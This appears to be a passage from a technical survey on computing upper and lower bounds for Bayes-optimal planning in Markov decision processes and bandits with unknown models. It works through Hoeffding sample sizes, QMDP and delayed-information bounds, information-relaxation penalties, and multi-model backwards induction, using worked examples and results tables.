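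Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. Let U be the true full-information bound, Û its estimate from N independent draws, and R the width of the range in which the values must lie. Then

P(|Û − U| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/R²).

To make this probability at most δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

models. With values between 0 and 10, an error of at most 0.5 and 95% confidence, this gives 100 × ln 40 / 0.5 ≈ 737.8, so 738 models suffice. A planner that wants an upper bound with that confidence should report Û + 0.5 instead of Û.

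The required number of models does not depend on the number of states or actions, although larger models take longer to solve. Halving the allowed error to 0.25 quadruples the required number to 2,952. A higher discount factor also increases it, because it widens the range of possible values. At γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and keeping the error within 0.5 takes 73,778 models.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the sampled values, so it often requires more models than necessary. In the two-world example, every sampled value is either 5 or 10, so using a range of 5 instead of 10 reduces the requirement from 738 models to 185. A normal approximation based on the actual standard deviation at p = 0.3 suggests that about 81 would be enough.

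Researchers often use fewer models than the inequality requires. *Inferential Induction* (2020) estimates the bound from 100 sampled models on a chain problem. With that many models and values between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error of at most 1.36 with 95% confidence. Over 100,000 steps, the bound and a learning algorithm's own value estimates moved closer together as data accumulated. This is expected, because the agent has less left to learn as its belief concentrates. The sampled models also become more alike, which reduces the sampling error.

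More samples reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the full-information bound and the Bayes-optimal value. With 73,778 sampled models in the two-world example, the estimate is very likely to be within 0.05 of 6.5, but 6.5 is still 0.35 above the Bayes-optimal value. In the problem with 100 actions, every model has the same optimal value, so a single sample gives the full-information bound with no sampling error, but that bound is still about 9 above the Bayes-optimal value.

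### A bound for each action

The planner can also calculate a separate upper bound for each first action. Let Q∗(μ, a) be the value in model μ of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that takes a first and then does as well as it can under its belief has an expected value of at most

U(a) = Σ ξ(μ) Q∗(μ, a).

The proof is the same as before, except that the first action is fixed and the agent may choose a different policy for each model only from the next step on. The highest U(a) is an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value. It is never above the full-information bound, because the agent must choose one first action for all the models. Value iteration already computes Q∗ for every action, so this bound takes almost no extra computation.

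| First action | Good world | Bad world | Upper bound at p = 0.3 | Best achievable at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9.5 | 5 | 6.35 | 6.035 |
| Risky | 10 | 4.5 | 6.15 | 6.15 |

The new bound on the Bayes-optimal value is 6.35, down from 6.5. The bound for the risky action is exact, because trying it once tells the agent which world it is in. The safe action reveals nothing, but U(safe) still counts later rewards as if the agent knew the world. U(safe) is therefore 0.315 too high, the earlier gap of 0.35 discounted by one step. The safe action has the higher upper bound even though the risky one is better, which matters for algorithms that choose actions by their upper bounds.

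The bound is 5 + 4.5p for the safe action and 4.5 + 5.5p for the risky one. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Above that point, the risky action has the higher bound, which equals the Bayes-optimal value.

With samples, the planner averages Q∗(μ, a) over the drawn models for each action and takes the highest average. Taking the highest of several noisy averages biases the result upward. With one sampled model, the result is that model's optimal value, so the expected result is 6.5 in the two-world example. This expected result falls towards 6.35 as the number of models grows. Getting every action's average within the margin at once takes somewhat more samples than for a single action. For two actions, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, 877 models are enough.

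### The same bound in POMDPs

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this approximation for POMDPs, where it is called QMDP. The planner first solves the problem as if the agent could always see the hidden state. It then averages the resulting action values over the agent's belief about that state and takes the highest average. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as assuming that all partial observability disappears after one step.

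QMDP applies to an unknown environment if we treat the pair (s, μ) as the hidden state, where the agent sees s but not μ, and μ never changes. If the agent could see the whole pair, its action values at the current state would be Q∗(μ, a). Averaging these over the belief gives U(a). The full-information bound corresponds to what Hauskrecht calls the MDP approximation, in which the agent sees the hidden state before choosing its first action. Hauskrecht proves that QMDP is at least as tight as the MDP approximation in every POMDP, also by swapping maxima and sums.

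An ordinary POMDP has a finite list of hidden states, so the planner can calculate both averages exactly. Unknown transition probabilities, however, are continuous hidden variables. According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), solving the resulting POMDP is infeasible because the planner would have to track a belief over every unknown parameter. The sampled version of QMDP avoids this because it uses only the current belief and doesn't calculate how that belief might change. As a result, it ignores the value of the information an action would provide. Planners can get tighter bounds by making the agent wait longer before it sees the hidden state, as Krale and colleagues do, or by penalizing it for the information.

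## Tighter upper bounds: delaying or charging for information

The full-information bound is loose because it gives the agent the true model for free before its first action. A planner can lower the bound by delaying this information or charging the agent for it.

### Revealing the hidden state late

QMDP assumes that the agent sees the hidden state after its first action and at every later step. Hauskrecht's fast informed bound assumes that the agent learns each state one step late, so when it chooses its next action, it knows the previous state but not the current one. Krale and colleagues extend the delay to two steps and call the result the tighter informed bound.

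Their example is a guessing game. The hidden state is x or y with equal probability. The agent can guess, which ends the game and pays 1 if the guess is right, or it can wait. Each time it waits, the state switches with probability 0.2, and the agent observes nothing. Waiting therefore teaches it nothing, so it should guess at once, for a value of 0.5. The three bounds are all higher:

- Under QMDP, the agent waits once, sees the state and guesses correctly, which is worth γ.
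- With a one-step delay, it waits once and learns what the state was before the wait. The state is still the same with probability 0.8, so the bound is 0.8γ.
- With a two-step delay, it has to wait twice to learn the original state. The state is then the same with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the bound is 0.68γ².

At γ = 0.95, these bounds are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.61. All three rank waiting above guessing, so an agent that followed any of them would wait forever and earn nothing. The same calculation gives 0.52 for a three-step delay and exactly 0.5 for a four-step delay.

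In the equations, delay changes the position of a maximum. For a known state s, QMDP uses

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The fast informed bound uses

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ max over a′ of [ Σ P(s′, o | s, a) Q(s′, a′) ],

where the outer sum runs over observations o. In the first equation, the agent can choose a different action for every next state. In the second, it must choose one action for all the next states that are consistent with what it observed, which can only lower the value. In both cases, the planner averages Q(s, a) over the belief and takes the highest result.

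For the two-step delay, the planner also needs values for the beliefs the agent can hold one step after knowing the state. This multiplies the computation needed for the preparation by up to A·O, where A is the number of actions and O is the number of observations. A third step would multiply it by up to another A²O², and Krale and colleagues do not pursue it.

Instead, they tighten the bound without a longer delay. In the guessing game, the agent's belief after waiting is still 50/50. The two-step method treats this belief as a mixture of an 80/20 belief and a 20/80 belief. But convexity allows any mixture of stored beliefs that averages to the right one, and the 50/50 belief is also stored. With that choice, waiting only postpones the guess, and the bound falls to exactly 0.5. Finding the best mixture requires solving a linear program for every belief in every iteration. A faster version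 picks each mixture once, favouring the most uncertain beliefs, and reuses it.

The table compares the bounds on some of their test problems. Computing times of more than a second are in brackets. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent has to open one but can first listen for unreliable clues. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. Hallway2 is a robot navigation problem. The "best policy" column shows the highest value that the SARSOP solver could guarantee within 20 minutes.

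| Problem | States | Best policy | One-step delay | Two-step delay | Two-step, cheaper mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tiger | 2 | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 36 | 6.42 | 8.31 | 8.15 (4 s) | 7.25 (5 s) |
| Hallway2 | 92 | 0.34 | 0.98 (5 s) | 0.89 (52 s) | 0.88 (777 s) |
| RockSample, 3 rocks | 201 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 12,545 | 20.9 | 28.5 (106 s) | 27.2 (413 s) | 27.2 (728 s) |

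In Tiger, the second step of delay removes more than half of the excess, but the best of these bounds is still about twice the true value. The linear-program version also gives 40.5 on Tiger, and it did not finish within 20 minutes on several larger problems.

Krale and colleagues also used the new bounds as starting values for SARSOP. In a maintenance problem with two machine parts, the solver needed 106 seconds with the two-step bound and 616 seconds with the one-step bound. With three parts, the gap between its upper and lower bounds after an hour was 10% of the value instead of 18%. The policies hardly improved. The benefit was almost entirely in the upper bounds, which put a tighter limit on how far the policies could be from optimal. On the problem with the most possible observations, 1,052, computing the two-step bound took so long that the one-step bound gave better results after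 ten minutes and only slightly worse ones after an hour.

### Why delay helps little with an unknown model

In the guessing game, the agent's information goes out of date while it waits, but an unknown model never changes, so knowing what it was one step ago is as good as knowing what it is now. The agent also sees the physical state without delay. The fast informed bound therefore equals the QMDP bound in this setting, and both give 6.35 in the two-world example at p = 0.3.

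A two-step delay does help, because the agent must choose two actions before it learns which world it is in. Its best plan, playing safe twice and then using the information, is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 6.5 = 6.215. With a three-step delay, playing safe until the information arrives is worth only about 6.09, so trying the risky action at once is better, and the bound is exactly 6.15.

The two-world example needs so little delay because the information has little value to begin with. Each extra step of delay only multiplies that value by γ. In the problem with 100 actions, only one of which gives a reward, the full-information bound is 10 and the true value is about 1. If the agent must make one choice before it learns which action is rewarded, the bound is 9.01. With two choices it is 8.13, and with ten it is still about 3.8. Computing the ten-choice bound requires the planner to search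 ten steps of the tree of future beliefs, and the bound was meant to avoid that search.

The RockSample results fit this explanation. Krale and colleagues point out that all the uncertainty is in the initial state, because a rock's quality does not change by itself. With three rocks, the delayed bounds agree to three significant figures. With eight rocks, the second step of delay lowers the bound only from 28.5 to 27.2, while an hour of SARSOP placed the true value between about 21.9 and 25.0. Choosing better mixtures does not help either. An agent that knew the state one step ago still knows it, so almost all the beliefs in the store are certain.

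### Charging for foresight

The alternative is to give the agent the information immediately and subtract a penalty for using it. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, developed this into a general method. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) traces the idea to Rockafellar and Wets (1976). In the early 2000s, finance researchers used it to price American options, which the holder can exercise at any time before they expire. An investor who could see future prices would exercise at the best moment, so a bound that allows this foresight without a penalty overvalues the option.

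Let a scenario ω list everything the agent cannot foresee, including the true model and the outcome of every random event. The planner draws many scenarios and finds the best sequence of actions for each. Each of these "inner problems" is deterministic because the scenario fixes every random outcome. If the planner instead reveals only the model and applies no penalty for using that information, the average optimal value is the full-information bound.

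A penalty z(a, ω) depends on the actions and the scenario. The only requirement is that its expected value is zero or less for every policy without foresight. For any such policy π, with return r(π),

V(π, ξ) = E[r(π)]

≤ E[r(π) − z(π)]

≤ E[ max over a of { r(a, ω) − z(a, ω) } ].

The first inequality holds because the expected penalty is not positive. The second holds because an agent that sees the scenario could still take the actions π would take, or choose better ones. The last line is therefore an upper bound on the value of every policy without foresight, including the Bayes-optimal one. This result is called weak duality, after a similar theorem in linear programming.

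To construct a penalty, the planner can take any function W(s, ξ) that roughly approximates the optimal value. At each step it charges the difference between the outcome and the forecast,

z = [ r + γ W(s′, ξ′) ] − E[ r + γ W(s′, ξ′) | s, ξ, a ],

discounted in the same way as the rewards. Without foresight, an agent's outcomes are sometimes better and sometimes worse than the forecast, and the charges average to zero. An agent with foresight can choose an action because it knows the outcome will beat the forecast, but then it pays for the difference.

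If W is the optimal value V∗, foresight gives the agent no advantage. After the charge, the agent's net reward for one step is the forecast minus γV∗(s′, ξ′). By the Bellman equation, the forecast is at most V∗(s, ξ), so the net reward is at most V∗(s, ξ) − γV∗(s′, ξ′). In the discounted sum of these bounds, all the terms cancel except the value at the start. The penalised problem therefore has the same optimal value, V∗, in every scenario, so one sample is enough to find it.

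Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, call this the ideal penalty. It is not available in practice because it requires V∗, and a planner that already knew V∗ would not need a bound. However, the same cancellation holds as an inequality for any W that is at least the right-hand side of its own Bellman equation. The full-information, QMDP and delayed bounds all have this property, and a penalty made from any of them gives a bound at least as tight as the original.

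Brown and Smith also explain why a crude W can be good enough. The penalty depends only on how W differs from its forecast, so adding 100 to W everywhere would not change the penalty. These proofs cover problems with a finite number of steps, and *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) extends the bound to discounted problems that never end, such as the two-world example.

### The two-world example with a penalty

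In the two-world example, let W be the full-information bound, 5 + 5p. The safe action has no surprises, because its reward is always 0.5 and the belief does not change. Its penalty is therefore zero. For the risky action at p = 0.3, the forecast is

0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.15.

In the good world, the outcome is 1 + 9 = 10, so the agent pays 3.85. In the bad world, the outcome is 0 + 4.5, so the agent receives 1.65. The average charge is 0.3 × 3.85 − 0.7 × 1.65 = 0, as required. Once the agent has tried the risky action, it knows which world it is in, so there are no further charges.

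| Plan | Good world, before charge | Good world, after charge | Bad world, before charge | Bad world, after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe once, then try | 9.5 | 6.035 | 4.55 | 6.035 |
| Try at once, then adapt | 10 | 6.15 | 4.5 | 6.15 |

Without a charge, the bound is 6.5. With the charge, the best the agent can do in either world is 6.15, which is the Bayes-optimal value. The agent has no reason to use its foresight, because the same plan is best in both worlds. The bound is also exact at every other p, because trying the risky action always leads to p = 0 or p = 1, where 5 + 5p gives the correct value.

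The same method tightens the bound much less for the problem with 100 actions. The full-information bound is 10 at every belief, so W is constant and the penalty covers only surprises in the immediate reward. The agent takes the right action from the start. The penalty reduces its first reward to the expected 0.01, but it then earns 1 on every later step, for a total of 0.01 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.01. The bound stays high because the agent skips the search and the penalty ignores the resulting improvement in its belief. If W is instead 10 once the agent has found the right action and 1 before that, the bound falls to about 1.02.

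### Penalties in larger problems

In larger problems, the inner problem can be hard to solve because every sequence of actions leads to different beliefs. In *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2019) avoid this by simulating a single path of beliefs under a good policy. They evaluate other actions by reweighting the rewards according to how likely those actions were to produce the same path. The planner then solves the inner problem only along that path.

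They also combine penalties with delay. Before Krale and colleagues, they defined a two-step delayed bound for finite-horizon problems and used it as W. In one test, a robot with unreliable wall sensors had ten moves to reach a goal in a maze. The best policy succeeded 91.96% of the time. QMDP gave an upper bound of 93.82%, the one-step delay 93.04% and the two-step delay 92.64%. A penalty made from the two-step bound reduced the gap between the bound and the best policy's success rate from 0.68 to 0.10 percentage points.

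Most of the computing time went to simulating the policy and calculating the penalties. This took almost four hours with the two-step bound and about seven minutes with the one-step bound, which left a gap of 0.38 points.

The inner problems can also show how to improve a policy. Brown and colleagues studied a shop that must order stock while demand changes in ways it cannot observe directly. According to Brown and Smith, a simple policy ordered too much, while the agent with foresight cut its orders before demand fell. This suggested a better rule that allowed for a possible fall in demand.

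### A ladder of penalties for bandits

Foresight lets a learning agent pick actions that are about to give high rewards by luck, and know which action is best without having to find out. In *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019) penalize these two advantages in stages. They study bandits with K independent arms, T total pulls and no discounting.

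For example, consider an agent with two pulls and two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm first and repeats it only if it gives a reward. Its expected total is 0.5 + (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 1.08.

| Penalty | What each pull pays after the charge | Work per scenario grows with | Bound in the example |
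|---|---|---|---|
| TS | The arm's true average | K | 1.25 |
| IRS.FH | The agent's estimate after T − 1 pulls of the arm | K to KT | 1.17 |
| IRS.V-Zero | The agent's estimate just before the pull | KT² | 1.08 |
| IRS.V-EMax | The same estimate, minus a charge for changes in belief | KTᴷ | 1.08 |
| Ideal | The same, with the exact charge | Solving the Bellman equation | 1.08 |

The TS penalty removes luck in individual rewards but lets the agent know each arm's true average. The best plan is to pull the best arm every time, which gives the full-information bound. Nobody can learn an arm's average perfectly in T pulls, so IRS.FH replaces the true average with the estimate the agent would have after T − 1 pulls. In the example, this estimate is 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure, so the bound is 2 × (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 1.17.

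Under IRS.V-Zero, the reward for each pull of the unknown arm depends only on the outcomes of earlier pulls. The first pull is worth 0.5 whatever its outcome, and the second is worth 2/3 after a success or 1/3 after a failure. This happens to give the exact value with two pulls, but not with five. If the agent can see that a failure will be followed by three successes, it keeps pulling the unknown arm and gets 0.5 + 1/3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 2/3 = 2.6. The Bayes-optimal agent, which lacks this foresight, would switch to the known arm after the failure. IRS.V-EMax also penalizes the changes in belief that the agent foresees, using the full-information bound as W.

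Min and colleagues prove that the IRS.FH bound never exceeds the TS bound and that the IRS.V-Zero bound never exceeds the IRS.FH bound. In their experiments, the IRS.V-EMax bound was lower still, but they did not prove that it always is. Brown and Smith's result does guarantee that it is no higher than the full-information bound. The computation required rises steeply. With five arms and 500 pulls, KT² is 1.25 million, while KTᴷ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

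Each penalty also gives a policy. At each step, the agent draws a scenario from its belief, solves the penalised inner problem and takes the first action of the solution. With the TS penalty, this policy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model and acts optimally for it. With the ideal penalty, it is the Bayes-optimal policy.

In the two-world example at p = 0.3, Thompson sampling draws the good world and tries the risky action only 30% of the time. With the penalty from 5 + 5p, the risky action is the best first step in both worlds, so the agent always takes it.

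The policies between these extremes adjust to the time left. On the last pull, Thompson sampling may still explore, even though the information can no longer be useful, while IRS.FH and IRS.V-Zero make the optimal choice, the arm with the highest estimate. When many pulls remain, these two policies behave almost like Thompson sampling. But a tighter bound does not guarantee a better policy. For arms with yes-or-no rewards, Min and colleagues prove limits on how far each policy can fall below its own bound. The limit for IRS.V-Zero is about half the limit for Thompson sampling, but both grow at the same rate with the number of pulls.

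In their main experiment, the agent had five arms with equally uncertain averages but very different amounts of noise. One observation was enough to estimate the least noisy arm's average to within about 0.1, while the noisiest arm needed 10,000. An agent with 500 pulls could never learn much about the noisiest arm, but the full-information bound assumes that the agent knows that arm's average exactly. IRS.FH did clearly better than Thompson sampling in similar computing time, and IRS.V-Zero did better still but took longer.

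The best results came from a related policy that calculates an approximate Gittins index for each arm, using the IRS.V-EMax penalty on one arm at a time. After 500 pulls, it had earned 88% of the full-information bound, the usual benchmark, and 94% of the tighter IRS.V-Zero bound. About half of its 12% shortfall from the usual benchmark was therefore reward that no policy could have earned.

### From bandits to unknown MDPs

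*Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) extends the method to arms that cost different amounts, with a fixed total budget. It replaces the number of pulls left with the number of times the agent can still afford an arm. When the budget is nearly gone, the simulated future contains few observations, so the agent explores less. The paper's policies reduced regret by up to 75% compared with a version of Thompson sampling that ignores the remaining budget.

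Unknown MDPs are harder than bandits because the agent has more counts to track. Once the planner has fixed a scenario, the belief in a bandit depends only on how often the agent has pulled each arm. In an MDP, it depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. With five states and two actions there are ten such counts, which can take about 47 trillion combinations within 100 steps. The agent cannot reach all of them, but solving the inner problem exactly still quickly becomes impractical. The single-path method of Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli is one alternative, since an unknown MDP is a kind of POMDP.

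A learning or search algorithm can also use these bounds. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) estimates upper bounds on the values of individual actions from simulated futures, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) uses such bounds in tree search. The 2020 paper on the duality-driven algorithm constructs the optimal penalty step by step, so the planner doesn't have to choose W by judgement.

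## Lower bounds from sampled models

Any policy's average value under the belief is a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value, but a bad policy gives a loose bound. A tight bound requires a good policy, which is hard to find without solving the whole problem.

The methods below consider only memoryless policies, which choose actions from the current state and time. A planner can evaluate such a policy in a known model by working backwards from the last step, without tracking beliefs. Memoryless policies also suit some uses better. For example, in a dissertation on medical decisions, Steimle wants guidelines for preventing heart disease that depend only on what a doctor knows at the visit, such as current blood pressure. Two well-established risk calculators give conflicting estimates of a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke, so the guideline should do well on average over both.

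### The policy for the mean model

The simplest candidate is the policy that is optimal for the mean model, the single MDP with average transition probabilities and rewards. Dimitrakakis solves this model, takes its optimal policy π̄, and averages the value of π̄ over models drawn from the belief. This estimates the right-hand side of

V∗(ξ) ≥ Σ ξ(μ) V(π̄, μ).

In the two-world example at p = 0.3, π̄ always plays safe, so the lower bound is 5. The action values give an upper bound of 6.35, so the Bayes-optimal value is between 5 and 6.35.

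The planner can't skip the evaluation and report π̄'s value in the mean model, because that value is not a bound. In the earlier waiting example, where rewards start only after the agent leaves a state, the mean model gives about 8.18, but the true average is 4.5. The mean model's value is too low if the agent instead receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays in the state. Suppose the agent stays with probability θ, which is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. If θ = 1, the state's value is 10, and if θ = 0, its value is 1, so the true average is 5.5. The mean model has θ = 0.5 and gives 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82.

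These errors do not arise if only the rewards are uncertain, as in the two-world example. The value of a memoryless policy is then linear in the unknown rewards, so the mean model gives the correct average. The best value any memoryless policy can reach at p = 0.3 is therefore 5.

Errors in the mean model can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose the agent must choose once and for all between the waiting state and a guaranteed 0.6 per step, which is worth 6. Waiting is worth 8.18 under the mean model, so π̄ waits and earns 4.5 on average. This gives a valid lower bound of 4.5, but choosing the guaranteed reward would have given 6.

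In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle (2021) finds that the mean-model policy can be nearly as good as the best memoryless policy when the models are similar. The gap between the two policies tends to grow as the models' parameters spread out.

### Backwards induction over several models

In the 2011 paper on tight lower bounds, Dimitrakakis avoids the mean model's error by keeping a separate value for each model. The algorithm, multi-MDP backwards induction, takes a finite list of models and their probabilities under the belief. It then works as follows:

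1. After the last step, set the value V(μ, s) to 0 for every model μ and state s.
2. Go back one step. For every state s, action a and model μ, calculate Q(μ, s, a) = R(μ, s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | μ, s, a) V(μ, s′), where the sum runs over next states s′.
3. For each state, average these values over the belief and choose the action a∗ with the highest average, Σ ξ(μ) Q(μ, s, a∗).
4. Set V(μ, s) to Q(μ, s, a∗) in every model, including those in which another action would be better.
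5. Repeat from step 2 until reaching the first time step.

In the choice between waiting and receiving 0.6 per step, the algorithm keeps both values for waiting, 9 and 0. It compares their average, 4.5, with the total of 6 from receiving 0.6 per step, and correctly chooses the 0.6 per step.

Step 4 makes the result a lower bound because it requires the same action in all models. V(μ, s) is therefore the value in model μ of a single policy, and its average over the belief is that policy's expected value. If step 4 instead kept the value of each model's best action, the averages at the first step would be the QMDP upper bounds. If rewards are never negative, the bound still holds when the calculation stops after a finite number of steps, because it only leaves out later rewards.

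The computation per step grows with the number of models times A·S², for A actions and S states, so the algorithm takes about as much computation as solving each model separately to get the upper bound.

Dimitrakakis compared the bounds on a problem with eight models as the belief went from very uncertain to nearly certain. The new lower bound was much tighter than the one from the mean-model policy when the belief was spread over the models, but the two coincided when most of the probability was on one model. The comparison covers a single set of models, so it shows that the improvement can be large but not how large it usually is.

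### Why the algorithm is greedy

Step 3 uses the agent's initial belief about the models in every state, but being in a state can be evidence about which model is correct. Steimle's dissertation, which calls the algorithm Weight-Select-Update, gives an example. Model 1 has probability 0.8 and model 2 has probability 0.2. The agent starts in state A and can earn a reward of 1 only by passing through state B. In A, action 1 leads to B with probability 0.1 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2, while action 2 leads to B with probability 0.1 in both. In B, action 2 earns the reward in model 1 and action 1 earns it in model 2.

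| Action in A | Action in B | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

The algorithm starts with B, where model 1 seems four times as likely as model 2, so it chooses action 2 there. This limits the average to 0.08. But an agent that took action 1 in A and reached B should assign model 2 a probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The best policy takes action 1 in both states and is worth 0.18, though the dissertation mistakenly gives 0.72. The algorithm's answer of 0.08 is still a valid lower bound, because it is the correct value of the policy the algorithm found.

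The correct choice in B depends on what the agent does in A, which the algorithm has not yet determined. This problem does not arise in an ordinary MDP, where the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. An earlier version of Dimitrakakis's paper called the algorithm's result the optimal stationary policy, but the final version calls it near-optimal.

Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Steimle proves this by turning a logical formula into a set of models. Each state stands for a variable that the agent sets to true or false, and each model stands for one clause. A policy that succeeds in every model is then an assignment that satisfies the formula. The problem is at least as hard when the agent wants to do well in the worst model instead of on average. Bovy and colleagues prove that it is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations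 and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Some deterministic policy is always optimal for the average, but the agent may have to randomise to do best in the worst case.

In practice, the greedy algorithm often finds a policy nearly as good as the best memoryless one. Steimle tested it on random problems with about four each of states, actions, models and time steps, increasing one of these at a time. The greedy policy was at most 1.0% worse than the best memoryless policy, which a solver had found to within 1%. The mean-model policy was 3.5% worse on average and 51.9% worse in one case.

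On 2,800 such problems, the best memoryless policy was on average 0.46% below the full-information bound, and never more than 5.01% below. The tests favoured memoryless policies because all models had the same rewards, and the agent could move from any state to any other, with random probabilities and only a few steps to go. The results therefore suggest that learning is worth little under these conditions, but it can be worth more elsewhere. In the two-world example, the best memoryless policy is 19% below the Bayes-optimal value.

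### Correcting the weights

Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, fix the greedy step by making repeated passes over the problem. They start with any memoryless policy and calculate, for every time step, the joint probability that model μ is true and the agent is in state s. They then work backwards as before, but with these probabilities in place of the initial belief. This gives a new policy, from which they calculate new probabilities, and so on.

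No round lowers the policy's average value. The process stops when changing the action in a single state at a single time step can no longer improve the policy, which may still not be the best one. In Steimle's example, the greedy algorithm rates the two actions in A equally. If it picks action 1, the weights in B become 0.08 and 0.18, and the next round finds the best policy. If it picks action 2, the weights are 0.08 and 0.02, and the process can get stuck at 0.08. Changing only the action in A gains nothing and changing only the action in B lowers the average value, so improving the policy requires changing both at once.

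Su and Petrik compared the methods on models they had not used for planning. The table shows average returns over 50 steps, or 15 for the HIV problem. Returns in pest control are negative because they are mostly costs.

| Problem | Mean-model policy | Greedy | Corrected weights | Full-information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 201 | 203 | 204 | 210 |
| Pest control, planned with 1,000 models | −704 | −542 | −361 | −168 |
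| Pest control, planned with 100 models | −2,147 | −1,915 | −1,067 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

The weights made a large difference only in pest control. In the smaller version, correcting them closed more than 80% of the gap between the greedy policy and the upper bound. The larger version took 70 minutes to solve, compared with 34 for the greedy algorithm and 28 for the mean model.

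For HIV treatment, all three policies fall well below the upper bound, and the results do not show whether the policies are poor or the bound is loose. For inventory, a form of Thompson sampling that learns as it acts earned 327, so 323 is not the best achievable value. This method did much worse than the memoryless policies on the other four problems.

Su and Petrik also prove that in some problems, the loss from ignoring observations grows in proportion to the number of steps. The two-world example without discounting is one of them. Over T steps at p = 0.3, always taking the safe action earns 0.5T, while trying the risky action once and adapting earns 0.65T − 0.35 on average.

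### A guarantee that needs a stable belief

Dimitrakakis proves a limit on how far the greedy policy can fall below the Bayes-optimal value. Let d be the largest amount by which the belief can ever change from its present state, measured by adding up the changes in the probabilities of all the models. If no reward exceeds r, the greedy policy is within

d · r / (1 − γ)²

of the Bayes-optimal value. At any later step, planning with the old belief instead of the new one misjudges the value by at most d times the largest possible return, r/(1 − γ). Adding up these errors over all future steps, with discounting, contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

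This guarantee is uninformative if a single observation can change the belief drastically. In the two-world example at p = 0.3, one successful risky action raises the probability of the good world by 0.7 and lowers that of the bad world by 0.7, so d is 1.4. With γ = 0.9, the greedy policy is guaranteed to be within 140 of the optimum, but no policy can earn more than 10. The actual difference between the greedy policy and the optimum is 1.15.

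The guarantee is below 10 only if d is less than 0.1, which means p can never move by as much as 0.05. If the agent can find out which model is true, p will eventually move much further than this, unless the agent is nearly certain already. The theorem is therefore useful mainly when there is little left to learn, which is also when a memoryless policy loses little.

### Drawing the models from the belief

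If there are infinitely many possible models, the planner can draw n of them from the belief, give each a weight of 1/n, and run the same algorithm. Dimitrakakis calls this multi-sample backwards induction. For returns between 0 and c and an acceptable average loss of ε, the stated number of models is

n = (3c/ε)³.

With c = 10 and ε = 1, this is 27,000. Halving the acceptable loss multiplies the number by eight, to 216,000. Dimitrakakis considers such numbers impractical and reports results for at most 16 models when using the method in an online learning algorithm.

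The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over the sampled models overestimates the policy's value by at most c√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Otherwise the error is at most c. Choosing δ to balance these two terms gives an expected overestimate of at most 3c/n^(1/3), and setting this bound equal to ε gives the formula. The terms in the proof add up to only half of this bound, which would reduce 27,000 to 3,375.

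The proof's next step is more doubtful. It applies the limit to every policy at once and concludes that the policy with the highest sample average is nearly optimal. But Hoeffding's inequality holds for a policy fixed before the models are drawn. Here the planner chooses the policy after they are drawn, and it favours policies whose values those models happen to overestimate.

The usual remedy is a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of error for all policies. With A actions, S states and T time steps, there are K = A^(S·T) deterministic memoryless policies, and

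P(some policy's average is off by more than ε) ≤ 2K exp(−2nε²/c²).

To make this probability at most δ, it is enough to draw

n ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

models. K is enormous, but only its logarithm matters, and ln K = S·T·ln A. With four actions, 20 states and 22 steps, after which the remaining rewards are worth less than 1, a planner needs 30,683 models to get every average within 1 with 95% confidence. The policy with the highest average is then within 2 of the best memoryless policy, since the averages for both could be off by 1. Getting within 1 of the best takes 122,732 models.

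Dimitrakakis's formula concerns the average loss, which is easier to bound. The policy with the highest sample average has an average loss of at most c√(ln K/(2n)), so about 30,500 models are enough for an average loss of 1 in this problem. The stated figure of 27,000 is close to this only by coincidence, because it does not depend on the number of states. With 200 states, the bound above requires about 305,000 models.

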